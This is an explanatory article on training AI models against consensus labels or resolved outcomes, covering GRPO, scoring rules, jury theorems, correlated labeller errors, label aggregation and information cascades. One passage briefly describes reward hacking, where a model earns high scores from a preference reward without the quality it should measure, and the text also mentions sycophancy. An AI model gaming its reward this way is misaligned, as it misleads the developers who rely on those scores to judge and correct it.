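# Training AI models on human consensus or on resolved outcomes

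## Three kinds of training signal and what each one rewards

Training adjusts a machine-learning model's internal numbers so that its outputs come closer to a target. Often the target comes from people: the label most annotators chose for a photograph, the price traders settled on in a prediction market, the answer a rater liked better, or the diagnosis a panel of doctors agreed on. In other cases it comes from an event, such as an election, or from a check, such as a biopsy. A *consensus label* is a target made from the agreement of people or of several models. A *resolved outcome* is a recorded answer that an event or a check has settled.

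Consensus labels are useful because they usually agree with outcomes. But when many people are wrong in the same way, a model trained on their agreement gets its best score by repeating the mistake, and nothing in its training will correct it. Consensus labels are cheap to collect and available early, whereas outcomes can take years and any one of them may be a fluke. The better choice for a developer therefore isn't obvious, and it depends partly on how the training works.

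### How language models learn

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, begin with pretraining. The developer runs a very large amount of text through a network and, at each point, adjusts the network to give more probability to the word or piece of a word that actually came next. The resulting base model continues text but does not yet answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, explains that a base model given "What is the capital of France?" may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" Pretraining teaches the model to imitate what people wrote, including many false statements.

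In supervised fine-tuning, developers apply the same procedure to questions paired with good answers, and the model learns to answer in that form. The answers still come from a person or a stronger model, which limits how good the trained model can become. Verma (2026) points out in *What Broke & Why*, a book on failed training runs, that a perfect imitator ends up only as good as the demonstrator.

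Reinforcement learning doesn't use example answers. The model writes its own attempts, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. For matters of taste, developers usually collect comparisons in which a rater picks the better of two answers, then train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict those picks and use its predictions as scores. For mathematics and code, a program can check the answer directly. According to Lambert, the standard recipe in 2022 was to train on about 10,000 worked examples, then build a reward model, then run reinforcement learning against it. By late 2024, an open recipe called Tülu 3 had added a final stage with checked answers on about 10,000 prompts, and that stage has since become far larger.

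Many of the experiments that compare consensus with outcomes use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced. It has four steps.

1. Take a question and have the model answer it several times. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 16 answers per question for the reasoning model it describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).
2. Score each answer with a reward function.
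3. Subtract the group's average score from each answer's score, and divide by the group's standard deviation. This gives the answer's *advantage*.
4. Adjust the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, with a cap on how far a single step can go.

In Verma's example, four answers to a maths question score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If all four answers had scored the same, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. The group average replaces a second network, about the same size as the model, that older methods needed.

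*DeepSeekMath* distinguishes the data a method trains on, the reward function, and the algorithm that turns rewards into adjustments to the model. GRPO is only the algorithm. It runs the same way whether the reward is based on a vote, a rater's taste or a checked fact, so a developer's use of it is very weak evidence of whether the model learned to follow majority opinion.

### Where the signals come from

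The easiest signal to obtain is usually an answer that people have already given. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, took the 512 yes/no questions with the most trading on Polymarket, a prediction market, and used each current price as the correct answer. A "yes" share pays a dollar if the event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%. Levy didn't have to hire annotators or wait for the events. Many earlier forecasting systems also relied on the crowd, and *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) criticises them for this and for often leaving resolved outcomes out of training.

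Approval costs more, at least from human raters. Lambert describes a small contract for comparisons as costing around $500,000 and lasting six weeks, with weekly deliveries, and says the buyer should expect to discard a good part of the early batches. Raters also have unintended biases. They favour long answers and certain kinds of formatting, and they reward sycophancy, which means endorsing a user's belief when it is false or unsupported.

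The reward model adds errors of its own, and training tends to exploit them. For this reason, DeepSeek did not use reward models for its maths and coding tasks. In the last stage of training, it used preference rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to *reward hacking*, meaning high scores without the quality they should measure. The rater in *DeepSeek-R1* was often itself a model. To build the helpfulness data, DeepSeek had an earlier model judge each pair of answers four times, shuffled their order, and averaged the verdicts, so the result was both an approval signal and a small consensus label.

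Outcome labels need no annotator, because forecasts resolve as time passes. This is the starting point of *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026). Developers who don't want to wait train on questions that have already resolved, but must then keep later news away from the model. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model with GRPO on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions. Because the model could search the web for each question, they needed several layers of filtering to remove whatever appeared after the question's cutoff date.

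Outcomes of real events are also "very noisy (and delayed)" (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*). Checked answers in mathematics mostly avoid both problems, but the check can still measure the wrong thing. In one of Verma's runs, the training score held steady at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

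| Signal | Who produces it | When it arrives | What it costs | What typically goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching people's answers | Annotators, forecasters, traders, experts, or a group of models | As soon as the group has answered | Little where a crowd or market already exists, more for experts | The model copies errors that the group shares |
| Winning raters' approval | People who compare answers, or a model in their place | Over weeks, with human raters | Some $500,000 for a small contract, far less with model raters | The model learns whatever pleases, including length, polish and agreement |
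| Matching a resolved outcome | Events, or a program that checks the answer | Seconds for a sum, up to years for an event | Little per label, but there is the waiting, or the filtering of past questions | A single outcome is noisy, and a check can test the wrong thing |

Some signals don't fit into a single row. A rubric, for example, is a list of criteria that a language model uses to grade each answer. Lambert reproduces one for a request to suggest museum exhibits. Its first criterion, that the answer names exactly five artefacts, is nearly a check, while another, that the language is engaging, is closer to approval.

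### One question, three targets

Suppose the question is whether a parliament will pass a bill by the end of the month. Someone who had read all the available evidence and judged it well would give a probability of 0.7. The crowd gives 0.6, and the bill passes.

A learner could have any of three targets here. The one we would like to use is 0.7, but nobody has it written down. The crowd's 0.6 is available before the vote. The outcome, recorded as 1, is available afterwards. (Raters supply no number at all, only a preference between two answers, and it could favour the better-written one.)

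The choice of scoring rule is separate from the choice of target. A simple rule is to penalise the forecast by the squared difference between it and the target. When the target is the outcome, this is the Brier score, which Afifi and colleagues used as their reward. A developer could also use the market price as the target in the same formula, and Levy trained against prices with a different rule, cross-entropy. Squared error and cross-entropy are both *proper scoring rules*, which means that a forecaster scored against an outcome gets the best expected score by stating the probability they really believe.

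If the model makes four attempts at the question about the bill and forecasts 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, the squared penalties are as follows (lower is better).

| Forecast | Target 0.7 (best probability) | Target 0.6 (crowd) | Target 1 (outcome) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Group average | 0.0225 | 0.0275 | 0.1275 |

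GRPO reinforces forecasts that score above the group average. When forecasts are scored against the crowd's number, it reinforces 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, most strongly 0.6, and discourages only 0.9. When they are scored against the outcome, it reinforces 0.7 and 0.9, and 0.9 by far the most strongly, although that forecast was overconfident on the evidence. Levy makes the same point with a die. The right probability of a six is 1/6, but whenever a six comes up, the training step favours a forecast of 100%.

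Suppose a hundred bills have the same prospects, and about seventy pass and thirty fail. Training on outcomes pushes the model's forecast towards 1 for each bill that passes and towards 0 for each that fails, and over many bills these pushes balance at 0.7. Training on the crowd's forecast pulls the model towards 0.6 on every bill.

Developers can combine these choices more freely than the methods' usual names suggest. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* has a model produce pairs of forecasts, ranks the two forecasts in each pair by how close they are to the outcome, and fine-tunes the model on the rankings. If the event did not happen, for example, a forecast of 5% ranks above one of 10%. The rankings have the same form as rater preferences, but they are determined by the outcome instead of a rater.

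### Herding and truth-tracking

*Herding* means giving the answer one expects from others instead of the answer one's own evidence supports. *Truth-tracking* means giving a different answer when the facts differ, even if the crowd's answer would stay the same. The philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge includes a similar condition, that a person knows something only if they would not believe it if it were false.

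We can test whether a forecaster tracks the truth or herds by changing the facts, holding the crowd's opinion fixed, and seeing whether the forecaster's answer moves. Suppose a committee chair has dropped her support for the bill, which lowers the best probability from 0.7 to 0.4. The news is in a document that few traders have read, so the price stays at 0.6. A forecaster who has the document and tracks the truth goes to about 0.4, while one who has it but herds stays near 0.6. A forecaster whose answer falls by 0.15, half as much as the best probability, is partly tracking the truth and partly herding.

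A forecaster can move towards the crowd without herding. Someone who knows little about parliament and learns that a busy market puts the probability at 0.6 has gained information and should adjust their forecast. The test therefore holds the crowd's forecast fixed and changes the facts.

A model's accuracy on ordinary questions is weak evidence that it tracks the truth. Crowds respond to most news, so a model that copies the crowd well does too, even if it never sees a price when it answers. A model trained to match prices learns which kinds of news traders react to and by how much, and it will probably underreact where they do. Only questions on which the crowd misses something can distinguish a model that copies the crowd from one that tracks the truth.

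Independence from the crowd doesn't guarantee a better answer either. One of Levy's trained models was asked for the probability that a ceasefire between Israel and Iran would break by a given date. It answered 100%, while the market stood at 0.6%, because it relied on a news summary, written by another language model, that wrongly implied the ceasefire had already broken.

### Random error and shared error

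Whether a consensus label is a good target depends on what sort of mistakes went into it. *Random error* differs from one label to the next and points in no particular direction. *Shared error* is a mistake that many labellers, or many labels, make in the same direction. If every label misses by a shared amount *b*, plus an independent random amount with variance *s*², the average of *n* labels has an expected squared error of

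*b*² + *s*²/*n*.

Adding labels shrinks the second term but doesn't change the first. The crowd in the running example is large, so almost all of its error is shared, and *b* is 0.1.

A resolved outcome, by contrast, has no shared error if the record is right, but its random error is very large. When the best probability is 0.7, a single outcome is off by 0.3 seven times in ten and by 0.7 the other three, which gives an expected squared error of 0.21. The crowd's expected squared error is 0.01. On a single question, the crowd's error is therefore about twenty times smaller by this measure, which is a strong argument for training on the crowd's number.

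Averaging outcomes reduces their error. If the crowd is 0.1 too low on every question of this sort, the average of 21 independent outcomes is as close to the true probability as the crowd's forecast, and the average of a larger number is closer. If the crowd is only 0.02 too low, it takes 525 outcomes to match it. A learner would need many more in practice, because real questions are not copies of each other.

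Imitation itself can filter out some random error. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small language models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The paper measured the correct solution's share of the total probability a model gave to it and to every wrong solution the error generator could have written. A model that merely reproduced the training frequencies would give the correct solution 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59%. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the share was about 49%, so the model gave correct solutions no more probability than wrong ones.

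I would not assume this always holds. Smaller models showed no preference for the truth even when the errors were random, and the correct answer prevailed over one other single-rule corruption, for reasons Krestnikov could not identify.

Shared error is worst when all the votes come from the same model. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) reports a chart-reading experiment in which each label was the majority answer among eight from the model being trained. On chart types absent from the training set, accuracy fell in all five runs, by 8.4 to 18.8 points when the model read each chart once. Where the majority had been wrong before training, notably on scatter plots, training reinforced the wrong answer.

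Voters with different weaknesses give a better training signal. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared three rewards for the same model and measured the gain on MATH-500, a set of math problems. Rewarding agreement with the true answers added 5.5 points, agreement with a panel of other models added 4.5, and agreement with the model's own majority answer added 1.5. Each reward had only one run, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but we would expect this order if other models share fewer of a model's systematic errors than its own extra samples do.

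## When pooled human labels recover the truth

The main argument for training on consensus labels comes from a proof published in 1785 by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician. He showed that if a question has one right answer, and each voter is right more often than wrong and makes mistakes independently, then the majority of a large enough group will almost always be right. A developer who buys several labels for each item and keeps the most common one relies on the same three assumptions.

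### Condorcet's theorem and misleading questions

Condorcet's jury theorem covers votes between two answers. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an encyclopedia article on the theorem and its successors, gives the modern version. Every voter has the same probability *p* of being right, *p* is above one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently of each other. The probability that a majority of *n* voters is right, for odd *n*, is then

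P(*n*) = the sum, over every *k* greater than *n*/2, of C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* voters are right. This probability rises with *n* and approaches 1. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. The votes behave like tosses of a coin that is biased towards the truth, and with enough tosses the bias shows.

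The theorem also implies that adding voters makes the majority less accurate when each voter is right less than half the time. If each voter is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 25% of the time with 11 voters and about 2% of the time with 101.

Labellers who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes because they have seen the same misleading evidence, learned the same wrong rule at school, or read the same unclear instructions. *Jury Theorems* calls these common causes and notes that a secret ballot does not remove them.

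Suppose three in four questions are straightforward, and each labeller gets them right 70% of the time. The rest are misleading, and each labeller gets them right only 30% of the time. The average labeller is right 60% of the time overall, but the majority vote of a large group is right much less often than it would be if each labeller had a 60% chance on every question.

| Number of voters | All questions equally hard | One question in four misleading |
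|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 71% |
| 101 | 98% | 75% |
| No limit | 100% | 75% |

Adding voters still makes the group more accurate, but only up to the share of questions on which the evidence supports the correct answer. *Jury Theorems* presents a general version of this result as more realistic than Condorcet's conclusion that huge groups are never wrong.

The misleading questions matter most for training. A single labeller answers them correctly 30% of the time, so a training set of single labels would include some correct answers to them. Taking the majority vote of 101 labellers improves the labels on the other three quarters of the questions, but removes nearly all the correct answers to the misleading ones.

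### How many independent labels a crowd is worth

A simple formula measures the damage from correlated mistakes. Suppose *n* labellers make errors with the same variance *s*², and the errors of any two of them have correlation *r*. The average of their errors has variance

*s*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

With independent errors it would be *s*²/*n*. The group is therefore worth

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

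independent labellers, which statisticians call its effective number. For 100 raters with *r* = 0.2, the denominator is 20.8, so they count as about 5. A thousand raters also count as about 5, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*.

The same variance can be written as *rs*² + (1 − *r*)*s*²/*n*. Adding labels does not reduce the *rs*² term, which behaves like a shared error. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived limits of this kind for estimates with jointly normal errors.

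The effective number is exact for the variance of an average but only a rough guide to the accuracy of a majority vote. In the example with misleading questions, *r* is 0.125, so no crowd counts as more than 8 independent voters. Eight such voters, with a coin toss to settle ties, would be right 71% of the time, while the limit for a crowd is 75%.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly people's errors correlate using ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. (One part of the dataset asks a slightly different question with two possible answers.) Ten human labels counted as between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. Nine language models counted as only 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 model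 judges counted as about 2.6, although the panel still outperformed each of its members.

The human figures are probably too favourable. Kohli had no independent record of the right answers and treated the majority answer among the 100 people as correct. The figures therefore exclude mistakes that most people made, which are the mistakes a model trained on majority labels would learn.

### Weighting the labellers

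A majority vote also gives everyone equal weight, regardless of skill. If an expert who is right 90% of the time votes with two novices who are right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time, and the developer would do better to ask the expert alone. But a developer without the right answers doesn't know who the expert is.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing the true answers. They had medical records in mind, where several doctors take the same patient's history and any of them may get something wrong. Their method starts with a guess at the answers, uses it to estimate how reliable each person is, then uses those estimates to improve the answers, and repeats the last two steps.

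Here is a small case. Five workers say whether each of seven photos shows a bird.

| Worker | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| B | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| C | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| D | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| E | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | no |

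1. **Guess the answers.** The majority vote gives the bottom row. On photo 7 it is "no", by three votes to two.
2. **Estimate each worker's error rate.** A and B match the guess on six photos of seven. C, D and E match it on five.
3. **Reweight the votes.** A worker who is right six times in seven has odds of 6 to 1 of being right, and one who is right five times in seven has odds of 2.5 to 1. On photo 7 the two votes for "yes" multiply to 6 × 6 = 36, and the three votes for "no" to 2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5 ≈ 15.6. If the two answers are equally likely beforehand, the probability of "yes" is 36/(36 + 15.6), or about 70%.
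4. **Repeat.** With the new probabilities in place of the first guess, the estimated accuracy of A and B rises to 95% and that of the others falls to 61%. The probability of "yes" on photo 7 goes to 99%.

Further rounds settle on A and B being right about all seven photos and the others about four. The majority was wrong on photo 7, if the method's assumptions hold, because three careless workers happened to slip on the same photo. (Seven photos are too few for trustworthy error rates. Real uses have hundreds or thousands of items.)

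The example gives each worker a single accuracy. The full method keeps a separate error rate for each true answer, and it also estimates how common each answer is. As *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets it out, the probability that an item's true answer is *k* is proportional to

π(*k*) × the product, over all workers *m*, of θ*ₘ*(label given | *k*).

Here π(*k*) is the share of items whose answer is *k*, and θ*ₘ* is the probability that worker *m* gives that label when the answer is *k*. The other step re-estimates π and θ by counting, with each item counted towards each possible answer in proportion to that answer's current probability.

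Separate rates are useful because a biased worker can still be informative. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example with two categories, the first of which covers 20% of items. Two workers label an item category 1 and a third labels it category 2. The first two mislabel category 2 items 40% and 30% of the time, while the third mislabels category 1 items only 10% of the time. The probability that the item belongs to category 1 is therefore 11%, even though the majority chose it. If the categories were equally common, the probability would still be only 34%. Adding a worker who chooses category 1 90% of the time regardless of the true category would not change these probabilities.

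Passonneau and Carpenter used Dawid and Skene's method on crowd workers' labels for the meanings of words in sentences. They collected up to 25 labels per sentence, for less than half the cost of the conventional approach with trained annotators. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared the method with majority vote in a simulation with three labels per item. When annotators' error rates depended on the true category, the method recovered the right label for 88.1% of items and majority vote for 79.4%. When error rates did not depend on the category and no annotator was worse than chance, the figures were 88.7% and 85.4%.

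### When most workers share an error

The method treats agreement as a sign of accuracy, which is reasonable only if the workers err independently. Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025), in *How wise is the crowd*, argue that competence can be inferred from agreement when people's estimates are independent and unbiased. But the table of bird photos doesn't show whether A and B are independent. If they had copied their answers from the same website, the table would be the same, and the method would give them the same high weight.

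The method also can't distinguish, from the labels alone, a crowd that is mostly right from one that is mostly wrong. Swapping "yes" and "no" in every true answer, and swapping each worker's error rates to match, leaves the observed labels just as probable. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that choosing between the two versions requires an outside assumption. Starting from the majority vote amounts to assuming that most workers beat chance. Passonneau and Carpenter warn that the method cannot separate truth from lies if too many annotators give deliberately wrong answers.

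A shared misconception is a more common danger than deliberate lies. Suppose the same five workers label 100 photos: 50 of birds, 30 of empty branches and 20 of bats. Everyone labels the birds and branches correctly, but C, D and E think that bats are birds. The majority vote therefore labels 70 photos as birds. By that standard, C, D and E are perfect, while A and B have missed 20 of the 70 birds. Reweighting then gives C, D and E even more influence, and repeating the steps does not correct the error. A developer who dismissed the lowest-rated workers would lose A and B, the only two who labelled the bats correctly.

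Questions with known answers can repair this. Suppose an expert checks ten of the bat photos, and the developer fixes those answers at "no" throughout. C, D and E are now known to have labeled ten bats as birds. In successive rounds, the estimated probability that each of the other ten bat photos shows a bird falls from 73% to 45%, then 17%, then 2%, which corrects their labels too.

Checking five bats would not be enough. The 15 unchecked photos would still make A and B look worse than C, D and E, so the estimate would settle at about 96% "bird". Checking fifty birds and branches would not help, because everyone gets those right. The known answers have to include the kind of question people get wrong. If the developer doesn't know what kind that is, checking a random sample is safest. Bats are a fifth of these photos, so finding ten would take about fifty random checks.

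*VGGSounder* (2025), a dataset of labelled video clips, used Dawid and Skene's method to merge its annotators' votes. It held the answers fixed on a trusted subset and used each annotator's errors on that subset as the starting estimate of their reliability.

Without known answers, cleverer weighting does little against correlated errors. Kohli found that on one part of ChaosNLI, Dawid and Skene's method got 70.7% of items right when it combined the nine language models, while a plain majority vote got 72.0%. More judges don't necessarily help either. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives a case in which every judge is better than chance, but a method that assumes independence keeps making a fixed share of errors however many judges it combines. When the true answer is "yes", the judges in this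 case tend to agree strongly with one another, and sometimes they agree on "no". The method treats their agreement as overwhelming evidence, because independent judges would almost never agree on a wrong answer in such numbers.

In this construction, the judges agree strongly only when the answer is "yes". A method that correctly modeled the dependence between judges could therefore treat near-unanimity in either direction as a sign of "yes", and its error rate would approach zero as the number of judges grew. But the developer would have to know how the judges' agreement relates to the truth, and checked answers are the most direct way to find out.

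### Questions without a single answer

So far, we have assumed that each question has one right answer. That assumption is safe when labeling photos of bats, but much less safe when judging whether a comment is toxic or whether one sentence implies another. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015) that annotation projects were wrong to treat disagreement among annotators as a defect, because it often reflects ambiguous text or vague categories.

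Some readers will think that "A man is performing" follows from "A man is standing on a stage with a guitar". Others will object that he may be packing up. Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski collected many ratings for such pairs in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019). Disagreements often persisted as they added raters and varied the amount of context, which carelessness would not explain well.

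If 62 people in 100 say that a sentence follows, 13 say that it contradicts and 25 say neither, a majority label keeps only "follows", and the model gets the same target as if all 100 had agreed. Developers can instead train on the full spread, with targets of 0.62, 0.13 and 0.25. They usually do this with cross-entropy, the penalty that pretraining also uses. Because cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, the expected penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the shares of people who gave each answer. Training on all 100 labels one at a time has the same optimum, so developers need no special method beyond keeping the minority's labels.

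Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, compared two versions of a small language model fine-tuned on 2,179 items from ChaosNLI, one trained on majority labels and the other on the full spread of 100 answers per item. They chose the most popular answer about equally often, on 76.9% of new items for the majority-label model and 77.8% for the full-spread model. But the full-spread model's uncertainty matched human disagreement more closely, with a correlation of 0.64 compared with 0.49 for the majority-label model.

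To test whether any softening of the labels would have the same effect, Kohli also tried label smoothing, which moves a fixed amount of probability from the majority answer to the others on every item. The correlation did not exceed 0.49 at any setting. Smoothing makes the model less sure of everything but carries no information about which items are ambiguous.

Learning the full spread of human answers takes more labels than finding the majority answer, though perhaps fewer than one would expect. Using about ten annotators per item brought the model's probabilities closer to the human shares, with most of the improvement that 100 would give. Learning which items divide people took 20 to 50 annotators per item. Many datasets have three to five labels per item, which is often enough to find the majority answer but gives only a rough estimate of how many people hold a minority view. If 13%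 of people hold a view, five annotators will miss it about half the time.

Toxicity raises a further problem, because the answer may depend on who is asked. In a general pool of workers, the majority can outvote the people a comment attacks. *Jury Learning* (Mitchell Gordon and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that models each annotator separately. Whoever deploys it chooses the make-up of a jury, for instance one with more women for comments about women, and the system predicts how that jury would vote. When practitioners chose their own juries, the verdict changed on 14% of items. Averaging more labels from the original pool would not have produced those changes, because that pool was the wrong group to ask.

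The target may also be different here, because the developer may want to know how people in some group would react to a comment. Their reactions are then the facts in question, and a sufficiently large and representative sample records them directly. In that case, the shared error discussed in the earlier sections would be a biased choice of people. If the developer instead wants to know whether the comment is harmful, people's reactions are only evidence, and everyone can be mistaken.

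For questions with a definite answer, training on the full spread of labels is usually a mistake. If 30% of workers say that a bat is a bird, the model learns to give that falsehood a probability of 30%. Some disagreement is noise from workers who misread the question or click at random, and a model gains nothing by learning to reproduce it. This noise should shrink when workers get clearer instructions or more time, and workers who answered carelessly will often answer differently if asked again a week later, while real differences of interpretation should persist in both cases.

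Votes work best where the categories are clear, and the same seems to hold when the labellers are models. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (de-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz, 2026) found that the majority label of eleven language models came very close to human labels for sorting encyclopedia entries, but less close for judging why one scientific paper cites another.

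### Whether a learner can outdo its labels

A model can become more accurate than its training labels even if each example has only one label. Suppose workers mislabel 30% of photos at random. Among photos that look alike, 70% of the labels are still right. A model that can't memorise every photo will learn this 70/30 split, and if it picks the more probable answer, it can be right nearly every time. This works like a majority vote across similar photos, so a developer with a fixed budget may do as well with one label on each of many photos as with many labels on each of a few.

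In *Deep Learning Is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), David Rolnick and colleagues trained networks on a standard set of handwritten digits, adding 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. The networks still classified more than 90% of test images correctly. The random labels were spread over all ten digits, so the correct label remained the most common one for each shape.

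If the error rates are known, the developer can also correct for them directly. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* starts from the relation

share labelled "yes" = *a* + (*b* − *a*) × true share of "yes",

where *a* is the probability that a worker says "yes" when the truth is "no", and *b* the probability when the truth is "yes". Suppose *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.7, and workers say "yes" to 40% of the photos taken at dusk. The true share is then (0.4 − 0.1)/(0.7 − 0.1), or 50%. The correction works even if the workers' errors are correlated with one another, so it needs less than Dawid and Skene's method does in that respect. But it does need the error rates, and they must be the same for every kind of photo. If there are many bats at dusk, and workers there say "yes" to 30% of non-birds, the true share is only 25%, and the correction has doubled it.

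Krestnikov's models had the same limit when the false rule was consistent. A learner can average out mistakes unrelated to a question's content, but it learns mistakes that depend on the content as part of the pattern.

Labels from a less capable supervisor contain both kinds of mistake. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied what happens when a strong model learns from such labels, as a stand-in for people someday supervising models more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new questions, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers.

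Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

(student − weak supervisor) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75%, and the strong model trained on correct answers 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. Students consistently did better than their supervisors. On language tasks, a version of GPT-4 that learned from a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a model four years older, performed almost as well as GPT-3.5. The training objective for that result included a term that rewarded the student for keeping to its own confident answers where the supervisor disagreed. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, students recovered much less of the gap.

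Burns and colleagues favoured the explanation that the strong model already had the relevant abilities from pretraining, and the weak labels mostly showed it which task to perform. That would allow the strong model to ignore mistakes it has no simple way to represent. It would not help with mistakes the model can easily predict, which may include common false beliefs about bats. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that human errors may be easy to predict because models have been trained on so much human writing.

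Shashwat Goel and colleagues later found, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), that the gains depend considerably on the student and supervisor having complementary knowledge. They also found that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes. If that continues, a student trained on another strong model's labels will be able to correct fewer of that model's mistakes.

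Weak judges can also replace only some of the checked answers needed to test models. Kohli cites a proof by Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt (2025) that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of checked answers needed by more than half. An evaluation that would need 1,000 checked answers without the judge would still need at least 500 with it.

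## Herding among people and among models

The workers who labelled bats as birds were all wrong because they shared a false belief. People can also give the same answer because they see what others have answered, or because they gain something by matching it. A consensus that forms in either of the last two ways can be wrong even when the group's members together have ample evidence to answer correctly.

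### Information cascades

Suppose people choose in turn between two answers, one of which is right. Each has a private piece of evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time, independently of everyone else's. They see all the earlier choices but not the evidence behind them. Everyone wants only to be right, and a person whose information is evenly balanced follows their own evidence.

1. The first person follows their own evidence, so everyone else can infer what it was.
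2. The second person also follows their own evidence. If it conflicts with the first person's choice, the two pieces cancel out, and the rule for ties applies.
3. If the first two people chose the same answer, the third joins them regardless, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. The third choice therefore reveals nothing, which leaves the fourth person in the same position as the third, and so on down the queue.
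4. If the first two people chose differently, their evidence cancels out and the third person starts afresh.

Economists call the situation in step 3, where people's choices no longer depend on their own evidence, an *information cascade*. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) developed the idea independently.

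The first two people are both right with probability 0.7² = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3² = 0.09. Otherwise they split, and the next two start over. A cascade therefore begins sooner or later, and the probability that it is wrong is 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or 15.5%. In general, if each person's evidence is right with probability *p*, the cascade is right with probability

*p*²/(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²),

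a formula that Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) give in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review of the field. The number of people doesn't appear in it. On average, only about 3.4 people use their own evidence before the cascade starts.

| Number of people | Chance that the majority of independent answers is wrong | Chance that the last person in a queue is wrong |
|---|---|---|
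| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 16.3% | 18.1% |
| 11 | 7.8% | 15.7% |
| 101 | 0.001% | 15.5% |

Even a very long queue is thus only slightly more accurate than five independent voters, and less accurate than seven. A developer who collected a thousand unanimous labels from such a queue and treated them as independent would think a mistake practically impossible. The actual chance of a mistake would be 15.5%, because the labels contain only two more pieces of evidence for the answer than against it.

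How often a cascade is wrong depends on how people break ties. In the 1992 model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, a person with balanced information tosses a coin. The second person therefore sometimes repeats the first person's choice against their own evidence, and the third can't tell whether this has happened. The cascade is wrong 24.7% of the time, compared with 30% for someone who ignores everyone else, so watching others helps only a little.

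Each person in this queue gives the answer best supported by their total evidence, including what they infer from other people's choices, so nobody is herding in the sense defined earlier. But people further back lose out, because they would learn more if those ahead of them relied only on their own evidence. Banerjee illustrates this with two restaurants. Diners start out thinking that A is slightly more likely to be the better one, by 51% to 49%. Of 100 diners, 99 have evidence for B, but the one with evidence for A chooses first. The second diner's evidence cancels the first's, so the second diner follows the slight initial preference and chooses A, and all 100 end up there.

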